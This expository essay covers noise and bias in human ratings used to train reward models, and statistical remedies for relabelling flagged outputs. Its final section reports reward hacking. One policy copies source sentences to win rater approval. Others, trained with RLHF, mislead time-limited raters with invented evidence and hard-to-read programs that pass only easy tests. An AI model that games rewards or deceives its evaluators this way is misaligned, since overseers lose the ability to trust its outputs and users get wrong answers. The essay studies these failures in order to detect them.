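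Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10 per cent of pairs where even those three were far apart. Raters were not allowed to choose a tie, but in 22 per cent of cases they disagreed and their preferences averaged out to about zero, so Wang and colleagues left those pairs out of training too. After this filtering, agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of the increase is automatic, since removing disagreement would raise agreement even among people answering at random. The filtering is also risky for developers who are looking for reward hacks. An answer that fools only some raters will split them, so the filter may remove the pairs that would expose it.

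The 0.489 can't be compared with the 0.49 for pass/fail videos because Wang and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-point scale, a four-point disagreement would count sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Regression on the grades and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch on the choices had almost the same overall accuracy, but the differences within individual categories were larger. The plain Bradley–Terry model scored higher than regression on reasoning (97.9 against 95.8 per cent) and lower on difficult chat (80.3 against 84.2) and safety (90.5 against 94.6).

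It also mattered how the training used the strength of a preference. With $d$ as the preferred answer's lead and $m$ as the strength, from 1 to 3, Wang and colleagues tried two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(d), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(d-m)$$

The scaled loss gives a strong preference three times the gradient of a slight one at the same score gap. The margin loss instead requires a larger score gap for stronger preferences. When the two scores are equal, its gradient is 0.95 for a strong preference and 0.73 for a slight one, a much smaller difference than under the scaled loss. The scaled loss almost matched regression, while the margin loss scored 91.5 per cent overall, no better than a loss that ignores preference strength.

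In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models were comparatively weak when trained on preference pairs converted from grades of individual answers. They suspect that people have different expectations when grading one answer than when comparing two.

### Equally good answers with different scores

A text reward model can also give different scores to answers that should tie. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. A reward model from Skywork scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, at −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

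Viswanathan and colleagues propose measuring two things separately. For answers $a$ and $b$ to one prompt, with differences no larger than $\epsilon$ treated as ties, they define

$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \;\big|\; a \text{ is better}\big)$$

$$S(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \;\big|\; a \text{ and } b \text{ are equally good}\big)$$

They call $D$ discriminative ability and $S$ specificity. On the Wimbledon question, with $\epsilon = 3$, the Skywork model had a discriminative ability of 83 per cent and a specificity of 25 per cent. Most benchmarks assume that one answer is always better, so they mainly measure discriminative ability.

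A reward model can do perfectly on such a benchmark and still be poor at recognising ties. Suppose quality comes in whole steps, and the reward model's error is always less than half a step. Every better answer then outscores every worse one, but two equally good answers almost never get exactly the same score. Allowing a tolerance helps only so far. If the errors are spread evenly over that range and $\epsilon$ is measured in steps, then for neighbouring levels of quality

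$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad S(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2-\epsilon)$$

The average of $D$ and $S$ is highest when $\epsilon$ is two-thirds of a step, where $D$ is 0.78 and $S$ is 0.89. Rounding each score to the nearest step would make both equal to 1.

Developers don't know where the steps are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them. They score each answer several times with random parts of the network switched off, measure how much the score varies, and group answers whose scores are too close to tell apart. They report that policies trained on the grouped scores were never significantly worse at instruction following and mathematics than policies trained on the raw scores, and were often much better.

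The method assumes that people can distinguish only a limited number of quality levels, and that preferences within a level are mostly matters of taste or bias. The data from Wang and colleagues don't settle whether this is true. Raters often had a consistent preference between two answers with the same grade. If those preferences reflect small but real differences in quality, grouping the scores discards useful information. If they reflect a shared taste for, say, longer answers, grouping removes something a policy could exploit.

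Lian and colleagues found that making scores too coarse can harm the generator. They added a second loss that trained the reward model to predict pass or fail directly. Accuracy barely changed, but the average score gap between passed and failed videos fell from 3.72 to 2.97, and the trained generator's motion quality fell from 0.330 to 0.115. They attribute the drop in quality to the smaller gap. However, their training method divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group, so shrinking all the differences equally would have no effect. It is more likely that the reward model lost finer distinctions between videos, which they also mention as a cause.

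### Psychiatrists with a shared rubric

Even experts with clear instructions can disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. They first practised together and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session, then graded eight qualities from 1 to 5, with a written description of every grade.

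Jafari and colleagues measured agreement mainly with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. The correlation was 0.27 overall, and by convention anything below 0.40 is poor agreement. For individual qualities, it ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly a response states the limits of an AI) to 0.30 for active listening.

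Averaging over more raters makes a rating more stable. If a single rater's reliability is $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The overall figure rises to 0.53 with three raters. Reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent, would take nine raters for the pooled ratings and 32 for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues object that an average across raters may match no psychiatrist's actual standard. On boundaries, the strictest psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the responses a 2, and an average grade of 2.1, because they lacked an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient, whose grades averaged 3.8, was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

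Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. But alpha can also be negative when one rater is consistently stricter than another. If one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though neither rater ranked any response above another.

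They doubt that more discussion would help, because the psychiatrists disagreed about what an AI ought to do, not about what the rubric meant. But developers could ask raters only whether a response says it comes from an AI, and decide separately whether it must. Narrower questions may partly explain why clinicians agreed much more when using the rubric of *VERA-MH* (2026), an automated safety test for mental-health chatbots. It cites an earlier study in which trained clinicians rating simulated conversations had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The conversations and raters were different, so the rubric may not be the only cause.

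The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts (their grades differed from the average by 0.60 points) than about those that might punish ADHD-related behaviour (0.46 points). Ratings may therefore be least reliable where an undeserved high score could do the most harm. This noise matters even more once developers select the responses on which the reward model and human raters differ most.

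### How strictness affects each scale

Suppose a lenient rater and a strict rater see answers A, B and C, and both think A is the best and C the worst.

| Scale | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Same judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five grades | 5, 4, 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Pass or fail | Pass, pass, fail | Pass, fail, fail | 2 of 3 |
| Pairs | A over B, A over C, B over C | A over B, A over C, B over C | 3 of 3 |

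A rater's strictness affects every grade they give, but it affects pass/fail verdicts only near the boundary and doesn't affect pairwise comparisons. The agreement that Lian and colleagues found with pass/fail verdicts therefore may not carry over to a task where raters differ mostly in strictness. In pairwise comparisons, raters might disagree about which of two almost equally good outputs is better, even if both outputs would easily pass.

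Developers who know which rater gave each grade can subtract that rater's average from it, as long as the raters saw similar outputs. In the example, this would make the two raters agree completely. It would also keep the sizes of the differences between grades, which pairwise comparisons and pass/fail verdicts don't record. It wouldn't help much with the psychiatrist who gave nearly every response a 2, because those grades contain almost no information about which responses were better.

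### Speech ratings and a reward model that stopped discriminating

At Meta, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (*GSRM*, 2026) trained a reward model for speech on five-point ratings. Raters judged how human the speech sounded in 6,579 synthetic dialogues, with an average of about seven raters per recording. When the researchers randomly split the raters into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.53.

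Shen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 between two half-sized groups of raters and treat it as the highest a reward model could reach. Their reward model reached 0.47 on conversations from a different speech system, which they describe as close to human consistency. But both groups' ratings are noisy, which lowers the correlation between them. If the raters' errors are independent, the average over all the raters has a reliability of about 0.70, and a perfect predictor would have a correlation with it of $\sqrt{0.70}$, or about 0.83. The reward model would then have had much more room to improve than the comparison with 0.53 suggests, and many of the gaps between its scores and the raters' would be its own errors.

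The researchers also rounded each average to a whole number before training. Recordings with averages of 2.6 and 3.4 both became a 3, which discarded much of the detail from the seven raters.

The main version of the model learned by imitating worked examples that ended in the human rating. In another setup, Shen and colleagues trained the model on only 500 such examples and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell as the predicted rating moved away from the human one. The model ended up predicting nearly the same score for every recording, and its correlation with the human ratings was 0.01. They call this reward hacking because a safe score kept the expected penalty low without the model judging the speech.

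For example, suppose the model assigns a recording a 40 per cent chance of being a 2, a 20 per cent chance of being a 3 and a 40 per cent chance of being a 4. Predicting 3 gives an average error of 0.8, while predicting 2 or 4 gives 1.0. The middle score therefore has the lowest average error, even though it is the least likely to be right.

Shen and colleagues had more success with a reward based on a bell-shaped curve:

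$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat y - y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted rating, $y$ is the human rating, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. An exact prediction gets a reward of 1, and any large error gets almost nothing. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 in the example, predicting 2 gets 0.43 on average and predicting 3 gets 0.31, so the model gets more reward by committing to a rating than by hedging. This reward prevented the collapse, but the correlation was only 0.27, compared with 0.25 after the first 500 examples.

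A reward model with nearly constant scores is useless for finding hacks, because the outputs with the largest gaps between model score and human rating are just the ones humans rated lowest.

Shen and colleagues used the successful version to train a speech model and combined two rating formats in the final test. Raters heard two recordings and answered yes or no for each on qualities such as pace and intonation. If both recordings got the same answer on a quality, raters then chose between them on that quality. This second question reveals differences that matching answers would hide, and raters do the extra work only when there is a tie. For overall naturalness, raters compared the recordings directly, and they preferred the trained model on 82 per cent of 50 prompts and the original on 12 per cent.

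## How rating noise becomes bias in the retrained reward model

Random rating errors mostly cancel out across thousands of outputs. They don't cancel out among the outputs where the reward model's score most exceeds the human rating, because picking outputs with high scores and low ratings also picks out ratings that are too low by chance. If the developers reuse those ratings as corrective labels, they train the reward model on rating errors that are nearly all in the same direction, downwards.

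### A gap of three points

A constructed case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that scores and ratings are on one scale, and that each equals the output's quality $q$ plus an error:

$$\text{score} = q + m, \qquad \text{rating} = q + e$$

The reward model's error $m$ has a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the rater's error $e$ has one of 1.0. Both errors are normal, average zero and are independent of each other and of quality. Subtracting the rating from the score removes the quality:

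$$\text{gap} = m - e, \qquad \text{Var}(\text{gap}) = 0.8^2 + 1.0^2 = 1.64$$

When two independent normal errors add up to a known total, each contributes on average in proportion to its variance. For a gap of 3 points, the average contributions are

$$\text{rater: } 3 \times \frac{1.00}{1.64} = 1.83, \qquad \text{reward model: } 3 \times \frac{0.64}{1.64} = 1.17$$

The score is therefore 1.17 points too high on average, and the rating is 1.83 points too low. If the score is 5 and the rating is 2, the best guess at the quality is 3.83. A developer who reuses the 2 as the label replaces an error of +1.17 with a larger error of −1.83. Under these assumptions, relabelling with the old rating helps only if raters are more accurate than the reward model.

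### Rare but large model errors

Reward hacks violate the assumption that the reward model's errors are normally distributed, which favours the method. Suppose 2 per cent of outputs are hacks, the reward model overscores these by a further 3 points, and the developers flag every output with a gap above 2.5.

Out of 10,000 outputs, 9,800 are ordinary. Their gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 1.28, so the flagging threshold of 2.5 is 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.5 per cent of these outputs, or 250, exceed it. The other 200 outputs are hacks with an average gap of 3, and 65 per cent of them, or 130, exceed the threshold. Only 130 of the 380 flagged outputs, or 34 per cent, are hacks.

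When the developers average four ratings of each output, the variance of the raters' error falls from 1.0 to 0.25 and the standard deviation of the gap falls to 0.94. They then flag 39 ordinary outputs and 140 hacks, so 78 per cent of the flagged outputs are hacks.

Reusing the single rating as a label has very different effects on the two groups:

| Flagged with one rater | Ordinary outputs | Hacks |
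|---|---|---|
| Number flagged | 250 | 130 |
| Average error of the score | +1.2 | +3.3 |
| Average error of the rating | −1.8 | −0.4 |

Relabelling greatly reduces the error on the hacks and somewhat increases it on the ordinary outputs. Across all 380 outputs, the average squared error falls from 5.0 to 2.8, even though two-thirds of the flags are false. Without any hacks, the error would rise from 1.8 to 3.8.

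The size of the gap also matters:

| Gap | Chance of a hack, one rater | Chance of a hack, four raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 24% | 76% |
| 4 | 66% | 99% |
| 5 | 92% | Over 99% |

Raising the threshold to 4 would leave only 9 false flags with one rater but catch just 43 of the 200 hacks. If the reward model overscored hacks by 5 points instead of 3, the same threshold would catch 157 of them. The method also gets more reliable as a hack spreads. If hacks made up 20 per cent of the outputs, 86 per cent of the flags at the original threshold would be correct. Most flags are false early in training, when a hack is still rare and easy to remove.

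### When raters share a dislike of lists

So far the false flags have fallen at random on ordinary outputs, and the reward model learns little from them about any particular feature. Now suppose raters score answers with bulleted lists 0.8 points too low, and the reward model has no such bias. Ordinary answers with lists then have an average gap of 0.8 points, so random errors need to add only 1.7 points to reach the threshold. The developers therefore flag 9.2 per cent of these answers, which is 3.6 times the rate for ordinary answers without lists (2.5 per cent).

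Suppose the developers retrain by regression, using the rating as the target for flagged outputs and the old score for all the others. The average target for an ordinary answer with a list falls by 0.29 points, because 9.2 per cent of these answers are flagged, with an average gap of 3.1 points. For an ordinary answer without a list, it falls by 0.08. A reward model that fits these targets will score answers with lists about 0.2 points lower relative to other answers, although its scores had no such bias before. The bias may be stronger in training on preference pairs, because a pair that the reward model orders wrongly changes its scores a lot.

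Hiring more raters with the same dislike of lists makes the flags fall even more disproportionately on list answers. With four such raters, the share of ordinary list answers that get flagged falls to 3.6 per cent, but the share for other ordinary answers falls proportionally more, to 0.4 per cent. The ratio of the first share to the second rises from 3.6 to 8.9.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the general point that neural networks often tolerate a lot of random label noise but absorb errors that share a direction. The paper illustrates this with the Bradley–Terry formula. If unbiased people would prefer answer A to answer B 90 per cent of the time, the formula puts A ahead by 2.2 points. If raters randomly record the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time, A wins 74 per cent of the comparisons and its lead shrinks to 1.0. When two answers are equally good, random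 mistakes leave the score difference at zero, but a shared bias that makes raters choose the answer without a list 60 per cent of the time puts that answer 0.4 points ahead. Collecting more ratings only increases the reward model's confidence in that lead.

### A format bias from a few hundred pairs

A very small amount of biased data can bias a reward model. In the ACL conference paper *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with a dataset of answers graded by GPT-4. They deleted the examples containing the format under study, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the other was the same answer without it. To measure the bias, they gave each reward model 200 test pairs that also differed only in format. An unbiased model would prefer the formatted answer about half the time.

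| Biased pairs added | Prefers the list | Prefers the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The base data had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 per cent is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14 per cent is about 100. With 200 test pairs, each percentage has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so chance could explain the first step for bold text but clearly not the first step for lists.

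The reward models were probably so easy to bias for two reasons. The two answers in each added pair had the same content, so only the format could explain the label. The researchers had also deleted the other examples with that format, so nothing in the data contradicted the added pairs. Real ratings would include both good and bad answers with lists, and the raters' bias would be weaker and less consistent. The result therefore shows how much harm a few hundred consistent labels can do, but it doesn't estimate how much ordinary raters would bias a model. It is still relevant to corrective labels, which are also few and often concentrate on one kind of output.

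Human raters do seem to have format preferences, though they seem to favor lists rather than dislike them as in the constructed case. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of a public chatbot site, 38.8 per cent of the preferred answers contained lists, compared with 31.7 per cent of the rejected ones. Part of that difference may come from content, since a model that gives better answers might also use more lists.

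The biases carried over to policies. Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to label a policy's own answers, then trained the policy on the best and worst of them with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The policies used more bold text and more lists after training, even when the reward model had been trained on no biased pairs. In a second experiment, they repeated the cycle with new answers from the updated policy each time. One round with 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as a single pass over 60,000, and later rounds increased it further. If bad corrections taught a reward model to score lists lower, it would presumably push a policy away from lists in the same way.

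### Coarse grades, scale ends and harsh raters

In the constructed case, ratings can take any value, but real raters choose from a few grades. Rounding to whole points adds an error with a variance of about 0.08, which raises the rater's average share of a 3-point gap only from 1.83 to 1.89. If raters used just 1, 3 and 5, the added variance would be about 0.33 and the share would be 2.03. Averaging removes rounding error only when raters' other errors spread their grades. If an answer is worth 3.4 and every rater is precise, all of them give it a 3, and the average is 0.4 too low. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that noise can change a grade by a little or a lot, whereas it can only reverse a choice between two answers.

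The ends of the scale cause a larger problem. If an answer deserves a 5, raters can err only downwards. With the rater error of 1.0 from the constructed case, and every grade above 5 recorded as a 5, the average grade is 4.6. Adding raters does not raise this average, so retraining on these ratings teaches the reward model to undervalue excellent answers. At the bottom of the scale, an answer that deserves a 1 gets 1.4 on average, which narrows the gap between the human rating and the reward model's score. The developers would then flag 56 per cent of the worst hacks, those that deserve a 1, compared with 65 per cent if the scale had no lower end.

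A harsh rater can cause many false flags. Suppose one rater scores every output a full point lower than the others do. When this rater grades an ordinary output, the chance that it is wrongly flagged rises from 2.5 to 12.1 per cent. If the harsh rater graded a tenth of the outputs, those outputs would account for about a third of the false flags. These errors mostly add noise when developers assign outputs to raters at random. But if the harsh rater graded all the medical questions, the retrained reward model could learn to score medical answers too low.

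### Labels that eight reward models rejected

The errors in the constructed case have known sizes, but it's hard to say how many real labels are wrong. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the human labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset with the scores of eight published reward models. For each pair of answers, they counted how many of the models scored the rater's preferred answer higher.

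| Reward models that agree with the rater | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The first two rows cover 25.8 per cent of the dataset. This is not the share of wrong labels, because in most of these cases some reward models agreed with the rater. If each of the eight models agreed with the rater at random, independently and with even odds, 36 per cent of labels would fall in those two rows, which is close to the 39 per cent for harmlessness. But only 0.4 per cent would fall in the row where none agree, so the 7.1 per cent there needs another explanation.

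Yeh and colleagues took 40 pairs from each row and asked three annotators to judge them again and explain their choices. The annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, which Anthropic's original raters could not. In one pair that all eight models had rejected, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original rater had preferred a response that suggested asking the dog to one that listed a bed, a pillow and toys.

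Yeh and colleagues then looked for the causes in three groups of pairs:

| Cause | No model agreed, and new annotators also opposed the label | Both responses bad | New annotators disagreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question depends on personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Raters value different qualities | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Raters set different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
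| Harmful advice in both | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The percentages in the first column fit 33 cases, of which 21 (64 per cent) were clear mistakes. If those counts are right, about half of the 40 sampled labels that every reward model opposed were plainly wrong. The table doesn't support Yeh and colleagues' description of the 64 per cent as the share of all human mistakes that fall in this group, because each column adds up to 100 per cent.

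The last column matters more for choosing a remedy. Most of the disagreement among the new annotators came from differences in taste, priorities and strictness, and almost none came from careless mistakes. Asking the same people to be more careful would therefore do little to reduce it, but averaging more raters or correcting for a rater's strictness might.

Yeh and colleagues cleaned the dataset by reversing the labels that conflicted with all eight models' predictions and removing the harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the rater. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged a policy trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as one trained on the original data 77 per cent of the time. The researchers also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72 to 83 per cent, but they seem to have tested each model on the version of the test set that matched its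 training data. Reversing and removing labels that conflict with reward models' predictions would make the cleaned test set easier to predict even if some of the changes were wrong.

Other estimates of label noise vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions, flagged 39.0 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's dataset, 3.6 per cent in HelpSteer (NVIDIA's earlier dataset of graded answers) and 47.8 per cent in a dataset built from Reddit votes. If 50 per cent of the labels were wrong, they would be no better than coin tosses. But a flag is ambiguous in the same way as a score gap, because it can mean that the label is wrong or that the model predicts poorly on that dataset.

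### Fresh ratings and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to use the first rating only to find an output, then label that output using new ratings. The new raters should not see the score or the first rating, or know that anyone flagged the output. Their errors are then unrelated to why the output was chosen, so they average zero. In the constructed case, the developers need new ratings for only 380 of the 10,000 outputs.

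| Source of the label | Total ratings | Hacks flagged | Average label error on flagged ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating, reused | 10,000 | 130 | −1.8 |
| Average of four ratings, reused | 40,000 | 140 | −0.8 |
| One rating to flag, then three fresh ones | 11,140 | 130 | 0 |

Paying four raters for every output is by far the most expensive option and still leaves a bias, because the developers use the same four ratings to select the output and to label it. The extra raters reduce false flags, but fresh ratings can do that too. If the developers kept only the outputs whose three fresh ratings also gave a gap above 2.5, they would have about 105 hacks and 16 ordinary outputs, so 87 per cent would be hacks. But this second threshold selects on errors in the fresh ratings, which brings back some of the bias. It is safer to label every flagged output with the average of its fresh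 ratings, even if the output turns out to be fine.

Fresh ratings don't correct errors caused by raters' shared dislike of lists or by the ends of the rating scale, because new raters would make the same ones.

Yeh and colleagues suggest a related way to spend a limited budget. Annotators would recheck labels that conflict with every reward model, and developers would assign extra annotators to cases where the reward models disagree. Different annotators would be better for the rechecks, because people who see their own earlier answer may repeat it. Yeh and colleagues also recommend a "both are bad" option, so that annotators don't have to pick a winner at random.

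If there is no money for new ratings, developers can shrink the old ones towards the mean. Suppose that quality varies across outputs with a standard deviation of 1.0, the same as the rater's error. On average, half of a rating's distance from the mean is then noise, so with a mean of 3, a rating of 1 becomes a label of 2. This method ignores the information in the reward model's score. If nothing else is known about an output's quality, the best correction in the constructed case lowers its score by 0.9 points for a gap of 2, 1.6 for a gap of 3, 2.8 for a gap of 4 and 3.6 for a gap of 5. Small gaps should therefore be mostly discounted, and very large ones corrected almost in full. The drawback is that a real hack with a gap of 3 keeps almost half of its undeserved points.

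Shrinking also requires an estimate of the rater's error, which can come from having two raters grade the same 200 outputs. If their errors are independent, the variance of the difference between their grades is twice the variance of one rater's error. For example, if the differences have a standard deviation of 1.41, each rater's error has a standard deviation of about 1.0. This test can't detect errors that both raters share, because those cancel in the difference.

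For preference pairs, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loss that corrects for random mistakes. If raters reverse each label with probability $\epsilon$, the corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)$ is the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over the random reversals, it equals the loss on the correct labels. It needs no new ratings, but it does assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. A search for large gaps violates that assumption, because it collects mistakes. A value of $\epsilon$ estimated on the whole dataset would be too low for the corrective pairs. If half of those pairs were wrong, the correct $\epsilon$ would be 0.5 and the formula would divide by zero, because such labels carry no information about which answer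 is better.

Correcting for harsh raters needs no new ratings either. Developers can adjust each rater's grades by the difference between that rater's average gap and everyone else's. In the constructed case, with 100 outputs assigned at random, the standard error of a rater's average gap is about 0.13 points, small enough to detect a full point of harshness. But a rater may look harsh because they notice flaws that other raters miss, so someone should read a sample of the outputs that rater graded lowest before adjusting the grades.

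A shared format bias needs a correction aimed at the format itself. Zhang and colleagues first tried deleting every pair with bold text or lists. That removed 57 per cent of the data, and accuracy on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4 to 64.4 per cent. They had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one for format. The Bradley–Terry loss trains the sum of the two, and an extra term separates them:

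$$\big|\rho(r_{\text{quality}}, n)\big| - \rho(r_{\text{format}}, n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimising the term makes the format score correlate with $n$ and the quality score uncorrelated with it. Many batches contain no bold text, which makes the correlation unstable, so the researchers grouped the pairs with formatting together and applied the term only to them. The reward model's preference for lists fell from 92.5 to 53.0 per cent, and for bold text from 89.0 to 50.5 per cent. Accuracy on difficult chat was 72.8 per cent, slightly higher than without the correction. The correction required no new ratings, but developers have to know which format to look for.

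### A random control sample

Developers can look for such a format by comparing flagged outputs with a random sample of all outputs. In the constructed case, if half of the ordinary answers contained lists, 78 per cent of the false flags would be on answers with lists. A real hack that used lists would produce the same pattern, so developers would still need raters to grade some answers both with and without the list.

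The developers can also use the random sample to measure how much selection has distorted the ratings. Fresh raters grade the flagged outputs and the random sample together. In the random sample, the new ratings should average about the same as the old ones. Among the 380 flagged outputs in the original case, without the dislike of lists, the new ratings would average about 1.3 points higher than the old ones, which is the average bias that reusing the first rating would have put into the labels. Adding 400 random outputs with one fresh rating each would raise the total from 11,140 ratings to 11,540.

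Developers inflate a reward model's accuracy if they replace only the flagged ratings and then report how well the model agrees with the corrected set. Medical researchers made a similar mistake when they compared a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one. They ran a third test only on patients for whom the first two disagreed, and assumed that the first two were right whenever they agreed. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, reported that this practice, called discrepant analysis, makes the new test look too accurate even if the third test is perfect. The US medical regulator, the FDA, advises against it in guidance that cites Hadgu and a 1998 critique by Miller. In the guidance's example, two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9 per cent. Retesting the other nine and correcting the older test's results raises apparent agreement to 99.5 per cent, although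 both tests were wrong about seven of the 211. Replacing the third test with a coin toss would also raise apparent agreement. The remedy is to retest some of the patients on whom the tests agree as well, and dividing the retests between agreeing and disagreeing cases can reduce the number needed. In an invented example from *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999), 800 retests divided this way gave the same precision as about 1,450 chosen without regard to agreement.

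## Reward hacking that human raters do not notice

Comparing reward model scores with human scores can't reveal a reward hack that raters score as highly as the reward model does. Raters missed problems of this kind in an early summarisation experiment, in tests of question answering and programming, and in a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released and then withdrew in April 2025.

### Summaries copied from the source

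In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters hired through the labelling company Scale AI chose the best of four summaries at a time, and the reward model learned from 60,000 of these labels. The researchers kept collecting labels on the current policy's outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during policy training, so outdated data can't explain the reward hacking.

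The raters preferred the policy's summaries to human-written reference summaries for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. These figures worried Ziegler and colleagues, who examined the summaries and found that the policy was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent of the time on news. Raters preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summary for 55 per cent of posts and 60 per cent of articles.

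The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but didn't mention copying. A rater can check a copied sentence just by finding it in the source, whereas checking a paraphrase requires understanding the source and comparing meanings. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters looked mainly for copying because it let them work quickly. The researchers didn't catch this in time, partly because labels arrived continuously. By the time they identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have trained on that rater's choices.

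The reward model learned the raters' shortcut, so its scores agreed with their choices. A careful reader might have preferred many of the paraphrases, but comparing the model with these raters could not reveal that.

Accuracy partly justified the raters' preference. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained to imitate the reference summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. The researchers thought accuracy alone didn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries. They concluded that the raters were judging by a different standard from the one the researchers had wanted the model to learn.

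They also warn against using the same pool of raters to evaluate a policy trained on their choices. A policy that does well in such a test has learned to please those raters, which a hack would also do. For later work, they recommend collecting labels in batches, which leaves time to check the raters before retraining. The group's next summarisation project, by Stiennon and colleagues, used a new set of comparisons.

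### Wrong answers that convinced raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose tasks with known answers so they could tell when raters were wrong. In the first task, the policy picked one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for it. Thirty-five raters with experience of reading and question answering could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. People without a time limit had established the correct answers.

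In the second task, the policy wrote a Python program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as truly correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model that had learned from general chatbot preferences and another with a reward model that had learned from judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they replaced the reward model with a fixed rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one student and another. By that measure, the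 rule agreed with students almost as well as they agreed with each other, so searching for gaps between its scores and theirs would have turned up little.

The table shows what changed with training. A rater's error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, counting only questions and problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

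| Task and reward | Human approval | Error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that true correctness barely improved. The raters put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the earlier ones. Their comments suggest that the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, so the student raters relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. One such program passed every test that a student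 wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests.

These results show two problems with searching for score gaps. First, raters approved about 70 of every 100 wrong answers from the policy trained on the general reward model, so at most 30 could have a high score and a low rating. Second, the rejections were unreliable. About half of that policy's answers were right, and raters misjudged 48.2 per cent of all its answers, so nearly half of the answers they rejected must have been right. A developer who used those rejections as corrective labels would lower the scores of almost as many right answers as wrong ones.

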